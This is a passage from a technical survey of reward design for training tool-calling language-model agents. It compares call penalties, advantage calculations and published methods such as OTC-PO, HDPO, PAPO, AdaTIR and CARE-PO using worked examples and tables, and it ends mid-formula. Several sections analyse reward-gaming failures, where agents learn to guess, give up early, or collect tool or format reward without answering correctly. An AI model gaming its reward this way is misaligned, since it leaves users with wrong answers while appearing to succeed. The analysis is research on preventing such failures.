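If every rollout in a group makes the same number of calls, the charge lowers all their rewards equally and doesn't change their advantages. For example, four rollouts with four calls each, two right and two wrong, earn 0.2, 0.2, −0.8 and −0.8 with a charge of 0.2 per call. Their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as without the charge. The charge also has no effect once the agent has stopped calling tools. Training then reinforces lucky guesses and discourages unlucky ones, but the group has no rollout with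 a search to compare them against, even if a search would have done better.

If all the answers are also equally right or wrong, every advantage is zero. He and colleagues call this advantage collapse, and it doesn't show up in the loss and accuracy curves. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) finds the same pattern in agents that operate phone screens. As training went on, the advantages clustered near zero, most severely in groups where every rollout succeeded.

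While the penalty remains, an occasional search doesn't help the agent recover. Suppose 16 rollouts attempt the question from the earlier example. One makes four calls and the other 15 guess, three of them correctly. If the searching rollout succeeds, its reward is 0.2, which is also the group's average, so its advantage is zero. If it fails, its reward is −0.8 and its advantage is about −2.05. Without the penalty, its advantage would be +1.73 if it succeeded and −0.48 if it failed. Removing the penalty would therefore let the agent recover, but only if it still searches occasionally.

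He and colleagues repair collapsed groups, where the rollouts are all right or all wrong, by adding invented reward values when they calculate the average and standard deviation. All-right groups then get a positive advantage and all-wrong groups a negative one. This change raised accuracy in mathematics by 4 to 6 points. But every rollout in a group still gets the same advantage, so the repair would not teach an agent whether to call a tool.

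Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaVT*, instead changed the questions. Their agent, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, sees a few frames sampled from a long video and can request closer views of segments it chooses. With ordinary GRPO and no penalty for calls, its calls fell almost to zero within seven training steps. The sampled frames often contained enough information to answer the question, so rollouts with calls did not reliably score higher. The model also often wrote calls that the software could not read, which contributed to the drop. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, kept its formatting nearly perfect and made no calls.

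Yang and colleagues randomly varied the number of frames shown for each question. With few frames, some questions became hard to answer without a closer look, so rollouts that called the tool could outscore those that didn't. This variation preserved tool use when combined with a reward and a generation rule that kept the format readable. Varying the frames makes calls more valuable on some questions, so it doesn't need a bonus that would also reward useless calls.

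### Training that collapses without any penalty

A training run can also fail for reasons unrelated to a penalty on tool calls. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in the style of Search-R1, rewarding only the answer. The reward fell to zero within 300 steps in all four.

The number of searches stayed nearly constant, so this was not call-count collapse. The model was becoming less likely to produce its own right answers, even while the reward was still rising. Deng and colleagues trace this to searches that appear in both right and wrong rollouts. By step 140 of one run, the first query in about 60% of wrong rollouts found the same documents as a query in a right one. Discouraging the wrong rollouts therefore also discouraged good queries. As those queries became less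 likely, the updates grew larger and more erratic, until the model wrote random text.

The fixed-penalty run of Tang and colleagues collapsed around step 250, within the same range, so the timing alone would not distinguish the two causes. The drop in searches suggests that the penalty caused the collapse, because searches did not drop in the runs of Deng and colleagues.

The remedy adds a penalty whenever an update makes a query or a stretch of reasoning from a successful rollout less likely. With it, all four models trained without collapsing. The 7-billion-parameter base model reached an average accuracy of 48.0% over seven question sets, compared with 35.0% for the best version of Search-R1 saved before its collapse.

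The 3-billion-parameter base model also settled on a single search per question, although its reward did not discourage a second. Deng and colleagues weakened the protection for the words of the final answer to make the model less likely to answer early. Accuracy rose from 24.0% to 37.2% on questions that link several facts, but only from 52.0% to 53.0% on single-fact questions.

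## Combining a call reward with the correctness of the answer

A designer can subtract a fixed penalty from the answer reward or, as EAPO does, multiply that reward by an efficiency score. A third option is to calculate correctness and efficiency separately and combine them only in the last step. The same efficiency score can lead to very different training depending on how it is combined with correctness.

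### Adding the score to correctness

One possible efficiency score is 1/(1 + calls), which is 1 for no calls, 0.5 for one and 0.2 for four. The table shows the rewards of the four attempts when the designer adds half of this score to correctness, and when the designer multiplies correctness by the score. Advantages are in brackets.

| Attempt | Answer | Tool calls | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
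| A | right | 1 | 1.25 (+1.10) | 0.5 (+1.59) |
| B | right | 4 | 1.10 (+0.78) | 0.2 (+0.12) |
| C | wrong | 0 | 0.50 (−0.49) | 0 (−0.86) |
| D | wrong | 6 | 0.07 (−1.39) | 0 (−0.86) |

With addition, C earns 0.50 for a wrong answer. Its advantage is negative here because the group contains two right answers. But if every answer in a group is wrong, the added score has the same effect as a fixed penalty and teaches the agent to give up early. Multiplication gives every wrong answer 0, so such a group has no effect on training.

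When Wang and colleagues added the tool reward to the correctness reward while developing OTC-PO, the model earned more by making fewer tool calls without getting the answer right. They found addition unstable and multiplied the two rewards instead, but they report the observation in a footnote without figures.

Adding a bonus for calls causes the opposite failure, too many calls. *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge which of two long answers is better, using search tools for Wikipedia, research papers and medical literature. A correct judgment earned a reward of 1, plus up to 0.5 for choosing suitable tools. Also giving the tool reward after wrong judgments made the model search excessively in both training and tests. Removing the tool reward entirely made it avoid the tools and judge less accurately. In both OTC-PO and *OpenReward*, adding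 the tool reward to the correctness reward let the model earn the easier tool reward without being correct.

Adding a call reward to the correctness reward does not always fail. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026), which trains a model to select tools for genomics questions, gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then adjusts this by at most 0.10 according to how many tools the model selects. A right answer earns at least 0.9 and a wrong one at most −0.9, so a wrong answer can't score higher than a right one by using fewer tools. Under GRPO, however, even this small adjustment would determine the advantages in a group where every answer is wrong.

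*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) subtracts a penalty only for calls beyond a budget that grows with the task's complexity. Removing the penalty lowered the combined result on three benchmarks by about nine points. In *AdaReasoner* (2026), which trains a visual reasoning agent, a tool reward with twice the weight of the accuracy reward raised accuracy on one test from 71.5% to 93.3%, while one with half the weight gave 70.6%. The danger in adding the two rewards therefore depends on how easily an agent can earn the call reward while getting the answer wrong.

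### Why multiplying still favours some guesses

Multiplying the call reward by correctness gives nothing for a wrong answer, but it can still make guessing the better strategy. Suppose an agent guesses a question right 30% of the time without any calls, and always gets it right after four searches. If the call reward is 1 for no calls and 0.2 for four, guessing earns 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 on average and searching earns 1 × 0.2 = 0.20. Training then favours guessing, even though its accuracy is 70 percentage points lower. Adding half the call reward to correctness makes searching the better strategy, with 1 + 0.10 = 1.10 against 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80 for guessing.

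Whether searching gets a higher reward than guessing depends on the ratio between their success rates under multiplication, and on the difference under addition. Four searches must make a right answer more than five times as likely under multiplication, or raise its chance by more than 40 percentage points under addition. On a harder question, where guessing is right 5% of the time and four searches raise that to 35%, both rankings reverse. Multiplication gives 0.05 for guessing and 0.07 for searching, while addition gives 0.55 and 0.45.

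Wang and colleagues argue that multiplication does not lower the best achievable accuracy. Adapting an argument from work on shortening answers, they conclude that the best policy has an accuracy of 1. That conclusion fits a model that can learn to answer reliably with the fewest calls, but not one whose guesses stay 30% correct. The danger has also occurred in practice. When Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model with OTC-PO in *CARE-PO*, its calls fell to 0.01 per rollout.

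Multiplying the two rewards can also give a correct answer a negative advantage in GRPO. B's advantage in the table is only +0.12, although half the group was wrong. If B had made five calls, its advantage would be zero, and with six it would be slightly negative.

A reward for correct formatting lets wrong answers earn reward again. If the software adds 0.2 for a well-formatted answer to the correctness reward of 0 or 1 and then multiplies the sum by 1/(1 + calls), a wrong answer without calls earns 0.20, while a right one after six calls earns 1.2 ÷ 7, or about 0.17. Wang and colleagues accept that their method rewards formatting even when the answer is wrong, because fewer calls still save resources. Their own efficiency score falls more slowly with each call, so a wrong answer is less likely to earn more than a right one.

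### Paying the call reward only for right answers

Many recipes add a call reward only when the answer is right. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, this is a form of multiplication, because the call reward scales the value of each right answer up or down and every wrong answer keeps the lowest reward. Zeng and colleagues tested a reward like this on their mathematics agents, giving a right answer 1 minus 0.05 for each call, up to 16 calls, and a wrong answer −1. Their 7-billion-parameter model went from 6.83 rounds of calls per problem to 2.77, with accuracy comparable to that of the version rewarded only for its answers.

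Under this reward, a right answer scores 2 more than a wrong one without calls and 1.2 more after 16 calls, so the call penalty can remove at most 40% of a right answer's advantage. In the guessing example, the reward is 0.80 for making four searches and −0.40 for guessing.

Rewarding calls only when the answer is correct does not ensure that the calls are useful. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the crop-and-zoom tool. In Qwen2.5-VL, the bonus increased both the accuracy gained from calls and the accuracy lost to them. It seems to have made the agent call the tool more often without making it better at choosing when to call.

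### How far the efficiency factor may vary

The failure in the guessing example comes from a factor that can shrink almost to zero. Ye and colleagues keep theirs between 1 − L and 1 + L, with L = 0.5, so that it ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. Let p be the success rate of guessing and q the success rate of searching. In the worst case for searching, every guess gets the highest factor and every search rollout the lowest. Searching still earns more if

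q × (1 − L) > p × (1 + L), which is the same as q ÷ p > (1 + L) ÷ (1 − L)

For L = 0.5 the right-hand side is 3, so searching earns more than guessing whenever it more than triples the chance of success, no matter how many calls it takes. In the example the ratio is 3.33, so searching earns at least 0.50 and guessing at most 0.45. If guesses were right 40% of the time, guessing could earn 0.60, which might be more than searching earns. A smaller L lowers the required ratio, to 2 for L = 1/3 and 1.5 for L = 0.2, but it also gives the agent less reason to save calls.

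A similar bound applies to partial credit. Ye and colleagues give a failed rollout up to b for the evidence it collected, and multiply this credit by the same factor. A failure can then earn at most b × (1 + L), and a success earns at least 1 − L. For every success to outrank every failure,

b × (1 + L) < 1 − L, which is the same as b < (1 − L) ÷ (1 + L)

With L = 0.5, b must stay below 1/3 for every success to earn more than every failure. At b = 0.3, the best failure earns 0.45 and the worst success 0.50, but at b = 0.4, a failure could earn 0.60. Ye and colleagues point out that subtracting a penalty for each step does not guarantee that successes earn more than failures.

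Ranking every success above every failure is not enough to prevent guessing. Plain multiplication satisfies the second bound, since every failure earns 0, but it still gives the guess that is right 30% of the time a higher expected reward.

*LexiHorizon* rewards making calls rather than avoiding them, and it keeps its factor in a much narrower range. Each call adds 0.5% to the answer reward, up to 15% after 30 calls. An agent that makes 30 calls and is right 80% of the time would earn on average 0.92 of a full answer reward, slightly more than the 0.90 it would earn if it answered directly and was right 90% of the time. The bonus can therefore make up for some loss of accuracy, but not a large one.

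### Separate signals in Alibaba's Metis

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, calculate separate advantages for accuracy and efficiency. Their agent, Metis, comes from Alibaba and has 8 billion parameters. It reads images and can run code or search for text and images.

One argument against adding an efficiency reward to a correctness reward is that no weight works well. A large weight on efficiency suppresses calls that the agent needs. A small weight has almost no effect after GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because differences in correctness dominate that deviation. The claim about small weights holds only for groups that contain both right and wrong answers. When every answer is right, only the efficiency reward varies, and GRPO enlarges even tiny differences in it.

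Their method, HDPO, works as follows:

1. The software computes an ordinary GRPO advantage over all 16 rollouts from a reward of 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for correct formatting.
2. It gives each right rollout a tool reward of 1/(1 + calls).
3. It computes a separate tool advantage by comparing right rollouts only with one another. Wrong rollouts get a tool advantage of 0, and so does every rollout if fewer than two are right.
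4. Training combines the two signals, with a weight of 1 for accuracy and 0.15 for tools.

Step 3 compares only right rollouts because the zeros from wrong ones would pull down the average, and a right rollout could then get a positive tool advantage despite making many calls. Among the four rollouts, A gets a tool advantage of +1, B gets −1, and C and D get 0. After weighting, the totals are 1.15, 0.85, −1 and −1. B loses a little for its extra calls but keeps most of the credit for being right. The efficiency signal is weak early in training, when few groups contain two right rollouts.

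The guessing example shows how much the combination matters. Suppose 10 of 16 rollouts guess and three of them are correct, while the other six make four searches each and are all correct.

| Combination | Average advantage, searching | Average advantage, guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | +0.88 | −0.53 |
| Half the efficiency score added | +0.48 | −0.29 |
| Multiplied by the efficiency score | −0.17 | +0.10 |
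| Factor from 0.5 to 1.5, worst case | +0.06 | −0.03 |
| HDPO | +0.78 | −0.47 |

HDPO stays close to the answer-only reward, and in this group it would favour searching for any tool weight below about 1.25.

Yan and colleagues varied the weight on five tests. Two of them, V* Bench and HRBench, contain questions about small details in large images, and CharXiv contains questions about charts from scientific papers.

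| Tool weight | V* Bench | HRBench-8K | CharXiv, reasoning | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 88.7 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 75.4 |
| 0.10 | 88.0 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 76.5 |
| 0.15 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 77.7 |
| 0.20 | 87.4 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 75.8 |

Metis used tools at a rate of 2%, compared with 98% for the same model trained on accuracy alone, and its accuracy rose by 2.3 points on average. This is close to call-count collapse, so most of the gain probably comes from better reasoning without tools. The best weight beats its neighbours by only one or two points, and it was chosen on the same tests. The experiment supports adding an efficiency signal of this kind, but it does not show that separate signals work better than a sum, because it has no version with a summed reward.

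### Direct comparisons

*OpenReward* is one of the few experiments that change only how they combine rewards. *ToolRLA* (2026) made a similar comparison within the score for a tool call, which covers the choice of tool and its parameters. Adding these parts instead of multiplying them raised the model's tool-error measure from 15% to 22%, because good parameters could make up for the wrong tool.

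In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of combining a correctness reward with an efficiency reward based on the number of calls. They trained Qwen3-8B on When2Tool, a collection of 18 tool-use environments. A right answer earned 1. The efficiency reward was 1 for no calls and fell to 0 at one call over the task's budget, which was one call for single-step tasks and three for the others.

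Their baseline adds the two rewards and applies ordinary GRPO. *GDPO* (2026) rescales each reward separately within the group before combining them. Yuan and colleagues' own method, PAPO, also rescales them separately, which gives each rollout an accuracy advantage and an efficiency advantage. If the two have the same sign, PAPO adds them, with a weight w on efficiency. If the signs differ, the result is

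accuracy advantage × [1 − tanh(w × |efficiency advantage| ÷ |accuracy advantage|)]

Tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the term in brackets stays above zero. Efficiency can therefore weaken the accuracy advantage but not reverse it. The software then rescales the results again. The next table applies this to the four attempts, with the efficiency score 1/(1 + calls) and w = 1.

| Attempt | Accuracy advantage | Efficiency advantage | Sum of the two | PAPO | PAPO, rescaled |
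|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +0.12 | +1.12 | +1.12 | +1.11 |
| B | +1 | −0.77 | +0.23 | +0.35 | +0.44 |
| C | −1 | +1.59 | +0.59 | −0.08 | +0.05 |
| D | −1 | −0.94 | −1.94 | −1.94 | −1.60 |

A plain sum ranks C, a wrong answer without calls, above B, a right answer after four. PAPO ranks B above C, but its last rescaling leaves C with a slightly positive advantage, so training still reinforces C a little. Yuan and colleagues guarantee only the order. When every answer in a group is wrong, their formula sets all the accuracy advantages to 0 and applies the efficiency advantage in full, so training again favours giving up early.

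| Training | Accuracy, all tasks | Calls, all tasks | Accuracy, hard tasks | Calls, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 1.40 | 75.7% | 1.47 |
| Rewards added | 87.7% | 0.33 | 82.2% | 0.69 |
| GDPO | 86.9% | 0.25 | 76.9% | 0.52 |
| PAPO | 89.9% | 0.33 | 84.9% | 0.71 |

PAPO scored 2.2 points higher than addition with the same number of calls. GDPO made the fewest calls but did barely better than the untrained model on hard tasks. Addition didn't collapse or lose accuracy overall, but on medium-difficulty tasks it scored 87.0%, slightly below the untrained model's 88.9%. When Yuan and colleagues used PPO instead of GRPO, their method again beat addition, by 88.9% to 86.3%, but it made 0.56 calls per question instead of 0.37. The comparison includes neither an answer-only reward nor plain multiplication, so it doesn't show how much the efficiency reward reduced accuracy, or whether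 PAPO would beat the method Wang and colleagues chose.

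## Penalties measured against the number of calls a question needs

A fixed charge per call weighs most on questions that need several calls, and a careful combination with correctness only softens that. Other recipes start from a reference count, an estimate of how many calls the question needs. The simplest of them charges only for calls beyond it:

reward = answer reward − charge × (calls beyond the reference count)

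The agent in the earlier example is right 20% of the time from memory and 70% of the time after four calls, and a fixed penalty of 0.2 per call made guessing the better choice. With a reference count of four, the four calls carry no penalty, so searching earns an average of 0.7, against 0.2 for guessing. If the agent makes six calls and is still right 70% of the time, it earns 0.3. It therefore has a reason to search but also to avoid extra calls that don't improve its accuracy.

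The effect of the penalty depends on the estimate of how many calls a question needs. If the estimate is too low, the agent is still penalised for calls it needs, and if it is too high, redundant calls go unpenalised. Designers have estimated the need for calls from the agent's own correct rollouts, from the share of rollouts that succeed, and from solved examples that a separate model analyses before training.

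### The fewest calls in a right rollout

OTC-PO takes its estimate from the agent. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe the current form in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, a later version of the OTC paper. In the GRPO variant, OTC-GRPO, the software finds the right rollouts on a question and takes the fewest calls in any of them as the reference count n. It keeps this number between passes over the training data and lowers it whenever a right rollout makes fewer calls. A right rollout with m calls then gets the score

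sin(π × m ÷ (m + n)) if n is above 0

cos(π × m ÷ (2m + c)) if n is 0

where c is the call limit, four for search and three for code. The paper writes the sine through an intermediate quantity, 2nm ÷ (m + n), which cancels to this form. The software multiplies the score by the correctness reward, so a wrong answer earns 0.

With a limit of four, the scores for right answers are:

| Calls made | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
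|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | | |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1 | |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The empty cells are combinations that can't occur, because a right answer with fewer calls would become the new reference. When n is above 0, the score depends only on the ratio of m to n. Making twice as many calls as necessary always gives 0.87, so a single extra call lowers the score much less on a question that needs three calls than on one that needs one.

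For the four attempts from the earlier example, n is 1 because A was right after one call. The rewards are 1, 0.59, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.43, +0.45, −0.94 and −0.94. B, which was right after four calls, keeps more of its credit than under the plain factor 1/(1 + calls), which gave it an advantage of +0.12.

The formula behaves oddly with higher limits. If a designer allowed 20 calls and set c to 20, making five calls would score 0.87 on a question that needs none but 0.50 on a question that needs one.

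### How the minimum can mislead

A lucky guess can set the reference count n too low. If an agent guesses without calls and is right 10% of the time, ten guesses have a 65% chance of including at least one success. A success sets n to 0, and because n never rises again, a right answer after four searches earns at most 0.50 for the rest of training. If guesses are right 60% of the time and four searches always succeed, guessing then earns 0.60 on average and searching 0.50, so training favours guessing. It does so less readily than with 1/(1 + calls), because four searches only have to more than double the chance of a right answer, instead of raising it more than fivefold.

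The minimum can also be too high. If every correct rollout makes two searches, n is 2 and the second search is not penalized, even when one was enough. Fang and Sun argue that taking the minimum within a group biases the estimate and fails to remove redundant calls.

Both errors come from measuring the agent against its own rollouts. Ye and colleagues add that this standard changes during training, because as rollouts get shorter, so does the shortest correct rollout, and the penalty on the others grows.

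### What OTC-PO saves and what it loses

On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 trained with PPO got 44.9% right with 3.28 searches per question, and OTC-GRPO got 44.4% right with 0.99. These two models differ in training algorithm as well as reward. Wang and colleagues also trained Search-R1 with GRPO, which is a closer baseline, and it got 39.9% right with 1.70 searches. OTC-GRPO was more accurate than this version and used fewer searches, though the reduction was smaller than against the PPO version.

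The PPO variant, OTC-PPO, has no reference count because PPO does not sample several rollouts of the same question in one step. It uses the formula for n = 0 on every question. The next table shows the published results averaged over seven question sets, weighted equally.

| Training | Accuracy, 3B | Searches, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Searches, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, PPO | 29.2% | 1.72 | 38.3% | 3.68 |
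| OTC-PPO | 27.4% | 1.02 | 39.8% | 1.47 |
| Search-R1, GRPO | 31.3% | 1.76 | 34.3% | 2.04 |
| OTC-GRPO | 37.0% | 1.33 | 36.1% | 0.87 |

At 7 billion parameters, OTC-PPO more than halved the number of searches and slightly raised accuracy without estimating how many searches a question needs. It still searched more on some questions than others, from an average of 1.04 searches on Natural Questions to 1.94 on Musique, whose questions link several facts. Rewarding only right answers already encourages the agent to keep searching where searching helps. Results for the smaller model give more support for using a reference count, since OTC-PPO lost 1.8 points on average while OTC-GRPO, which uses such a count, gained 5.7.

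The reward may not account for all the savings. Wang and colleagues also changed Search-R1's prompt, telling the model to make every search count and to answer directly when it needs no outside knowledge. They report no run with the new prompt and the old reward.

OTC-GRPO's loss of accuracy on Bamboogle, a small set of questions that link two facts, is not visible in the average. The 7-billion-parameter OTC-GRPO got 25.0% right with 0.78 searches per question, compared with 37.5% and 3.64 searches for Search-R1 with PPO. The GRPO version of Search-R1 scored 20.3%, but the paper lists the same accuracy and number of searches for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one entry may be a copying error.

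A question-by-question comparison on Natural Questions also suggests a larger loss than the 0.5 points in the headline accuracy figures. OTC-GRPO was right and Search-R1 with PPO was wrong on 7.3% of questions, while the reverse was true on 10.7%, a net loss of 3.4 points.

For mathematics, Wang and colleagues compared OTC-GRPO with ToRL, allowing three code calls per rollout.

| Model and test | Accuracy, ToRL | Accuracy, OTC-GRPO | Calls, ToRL | Calls, OTC-GRPO |
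|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |

No loss is larger than one problem out of 30. An earlier version of the paper reported 26.7% on AIME 2024 for the smaller ToRL model, which made its loss two problems. Calls fell by at least half in every row.

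*ToolSciVer* (2026) trains a model to check scientific claims with tools that read figures, and it tests the effect of OTC's efficiency score separately. Adding the score, with the rest of the reward unchanged, cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per question. Accuracy rose by 4.24 points on one test and 5.14 on another, and responses became about half as long. The prompt encouraged tool calls, so the agent had plenty of opportunity to make unnecessary ones.

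### Do larger models call more?

With PPO training, Search-R1's average number of searches roughly doubled, from 1.72 for the 3-billion-parameter model to 3.68 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on tools unless training penalises this. The larger model averaged 4.12 and 4.29 searches on two question sets, above the limit of four, so the count may include searches that the software did not run.

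Other results don't support a general trend. With GRPO, the same increase in size raised Search-R1's average only from 1.76 to 2.04. Among Fang and Sun's mathematics agents, trained with GRPO on answers alone, the 3-billion-parameter model made more calls than the 7-billion-parameter one on all four tests, including 2.52 against 2.02 per problem on AIME 2024. Chen and colleagues write that small models have fewer redundant calls to cut, but their method, EAPO, cut calls by the same share at both sizes.

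The number of searches a model makes depends at least as much on the training run as on the model's size. Fang and Sun retrained the 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 with GRPO and stopped after 200 steps because longer runs tend to collapse. The retrained model made almost exactly one search per question on all seven datasets.

### A recorded minimum with a steeper charge

Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, also record the fewest searches that led to a right answer on each question. They count an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference answer is at least 0.8. The reward is

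0.5 × word overlap + 0.5 × e^(−0.75 × extra searches)

where the second part applies only to right answers. A badly formatted rollout gets −1. A perfect answer earns 1 with no extra searches, 0.74 with one, 0.61 with two and 0.55 with three. The charge depends on the number of extra searches and not on their ratio to the reference. A fifth search on a question that needs four therefore costs 26% of the reward, compared with about 2% under OTC-GRPO's formula, so an error in the reference count does more damage on questions that need many searches.

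The method also changes the prompt during training. Every five steps, a language model compares good rollouts with bad ones and writes advice, which the software adds to the prompt along with one successful example. The finished agent doesn't need the advice.

Lan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with ReSearch, a recipe that rewards the answer but doesn't penalise searches. LightSearcher made 39.6% fewer searches, with similar accuracy. An experiment on HotpotQA separates the penalty from the advice and example:

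| Training | Word overlap | Right, by a grader model | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 51.3 | 63.1% | 2.16 |
| Penalty only | 49.3 | 58.1% | 1.03 |
| Advice and example only | 54.5 | 65.3% | 2.06 |
| All three | 54.1 | 64.2% | 1.62 |

LightSearcher's penalty alone halved the searches and lowered accuracy by five percentage points. HotpotQA questions usually need two facts, and an agent that searches about once is probably guessing one of them. With the advice and example in the prompt, the penalty lowered accuracy by only about one point, but it also removed only a fifth of the searches. Much of LightSearcher's accuracy therefore comes from the prompt.

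The agent may also give up early on hard questions. On three of four question sets, it searched more when its answer was wrong than when it was right, as expected if harder questions take more searches. On Musique, where it was least accurate, it averaged 1.26 searches when wrong and 1.34 when right. Lan and colleagues treat this as economical, but an agent that had learned to stop early on questions it can't answer would produce the same pattern.

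### Difficulty in place of a count

AdaTIR, Fang and Sun's method, measures a question's difficulty by the share of wrong rollouts in a group, much as EAPO does, rather than estimating the number of calls the question needs. It penalises correct rollouts only when that share is below 0.8. In a group of 16, four correct answers are enough to trigger the penalty, so AdaTIR treats a question as easy even if the agent gets it wrong three times out of four.

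The penalty for a right rollout is proportional to

sin(π/2 × calls ÷ call limit)

The curve is steepest at the start, so the first call adds the most to the penalty. Fang and Sun compute a separate advantage from this penalty. Before adding it to the accuracy advantage, the software clips it to at most 99% of that advantage's size and multiplies it by 0.9, so a right answer in a group with both right and wrong answers keeps at least about 11% of its accuracy advantage.

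With a limit of six calls, the four attempts get advantages of +1.06, +0.11, −1 and −1. B loses most of its credit because it made four calls, but training still reinforces it. When every attempt in a group is correct, the accuracy advantage is zero and clipping leaves an efficiency signal of less than 0.0001. This avoids the inflated advantages that Fang and Sun describe for such groups, but almost all the pressure to save calls then comes from questions the agent sometimes gets wrong.

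Tool calls fell more on easier tests. The 7-billion-parameter model made 28% fewer calls on AIME 2024 and scored 37.1% instead of 33.8%. On the easier AMC 2023 it made 29% fewer and scored 72.3% instead of 74.7%, and on GSM8K it made almost no calls. When Fang and Sun blocked the tool, their agent beat the answer-only agent by 4.8 points on AIME 2024, so it had become better at reasoning without code.

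The mix of errors changed too. On GSM8K, 91.6% of AdaTIR's errors came from not calling the tool when a call would have helped, compared with 32.8% for the answer-only agent. On AIME, the share of errors in which a wrong or unexpected tool result misled the agent fell from 57.7% to 38.2%.

The method had a much smaller effect on search. On seven question sets, a 3-billion-parameter agent went from 1.00 to 0.95 searches per question, and its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 31.3%. Fang and Sun suggest that factual questions need outside information more often, and that 200 training steps were too few for the penalty to take effect.

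### AdaTIR against OTC-PO

Fang and Sun claim that AdaTIR clearly beats OTC-PO, but the two methods had different call limits. They trained AdaTIR with a limit of one call and took OTC-PO's results from its paper, where the limit was three. All the models have 1.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Call limit | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Calls | Correct answers per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL | 3 | 23.3% | 2.2 | 10.6 |
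| OTC-GRPO | 3 | 20.0% | 1.1 | 18.2 |
| ToRL | 1 | 26.7% | 0.9 | 29.7 |
| AdaTIR | 1 | 33.3% | 0.5 | 66.6 |

Lowering the call limit from three to one nearly tripled ToRL's productivity without any penalty and raised it above OTC-GRPO's. Each method cut calls by about half relative to its own baseline. AdaTIR solved two more of the 30 problems than ToRL, and OTC-GRPO solved one fewer.

The experiment with and without clipping is more informative because both runs use the same limit. Without clipping, the efficiency penalty was added directly to the reward, and training became unstable at around step 1,100 and collapsed. The resulting agent scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 with 0.33 calls per problem, and 20.0% on AIME 2025 with 0.27. The agent trained with clipping scored 33.3% on AIME 2024 with 0.50 calls per problem, and 26.7% on AIME 2025 with 0.70.

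### Budgets that leave some slack

A penalty for every call above the exact minimum also penalizes an agent for correcting a failed call. LightSearcher's reward would take away a quarter of the agent's score for that one extra call. *Synthesize and Reward* sets a budget that grows with the task's complexity, so the agent can correct an error without losing reward.

When the budget includes slack, an agent gains nothing by making fewer calls than the budget allows. If the budget is five calls and a question needs three, the agent can make two redundant calls without penalty. Slack therefore suits tasks where a missing call is much worse than an extra one.

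### How many calls could the agent have left out?

CARE-PO, a method by Ye and colleagues, makes its estimate entirely outside training. They first measured unnecessary calls in 221 rollouts by Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that require web searches, files and code. A separate model marked a call as removable if the rollout could do without it or merge it with a neighbouring call.

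Of the 221 rollouts, 183 (82.8%) contained at least one removable call. Those rollouts averaged 5.7 removable calls each, and 68.0% of all calls were removable. The larger model made removable calls in a slightly lower share of its rollouts (80.2%) than the smaller one (85.7%), which is further evidence against the idea that over-calling grows with model size.

Ye and colleagues sorted the waste into three kinds, which can occur in the same rollout:

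| Kind of waste | Share of the 183 rollouts | Wrong answers among these |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that return nothing new | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeats of an earlier call | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| A useful lead that the agent ignores | 41.5% | 73.7% |

The most common kind does the least harm. In one rollout, only 5 of 20 calls advanced the task. Six of the searches returned a link to a World Bank table with the figures the agent needed, but the agent never opened it and reached the call limit without answering.

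These figures depend on one model's judgment. To check it, Ye and colleagues wrote a fixed rule for near-identical calls and applied it to 7,964 calls from a related experiment. The model judged 99.8% of the calls that the rule flagged to be removable. This confirms its labels for repeats, which are the easiest to recognise, but not for calls that return nothing new.

### A budget fixed before training

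CARE-PO sets the reference count, which Ye and colleagues call the reference budget, from solved examples:

1. The software takes a successful rollout with at least five calls from MiroVerse, a public collection of long research tasks.
2. A judge model reduces the rollout to the shortest chain of steps that still supports the answer. The length of the chain is the proposed budget, and the facts that the agent must retrieve along the way form an evidence list.
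3. A second prompt assumes that the budget is too low and looks for gaps in the chain. If it finds one, the judge estimates again with a looser budget.
4. The software discards tasks with fewer than two items of evidence, with a budget smaller than the evidence list, or with an original rollout less than twice as long as the budget.

Of about 64,000 candidates, 1,825 passed the last step, and training used 300 of those, with budgets of three, four or five calls. The original rollouts averaged 10.5 calls. The agent never sees the chain, and the budget doesn't change as the agent's own rollouts get shorter.

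The reward first converts a rollout into a cost:

cost = (calls + repeated calls) ÷ budget + share of the evidence not found

A call that exactly repeats an earlier one therefore counts twice. The reward is then

reward = value × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(g × (1 − cost))]

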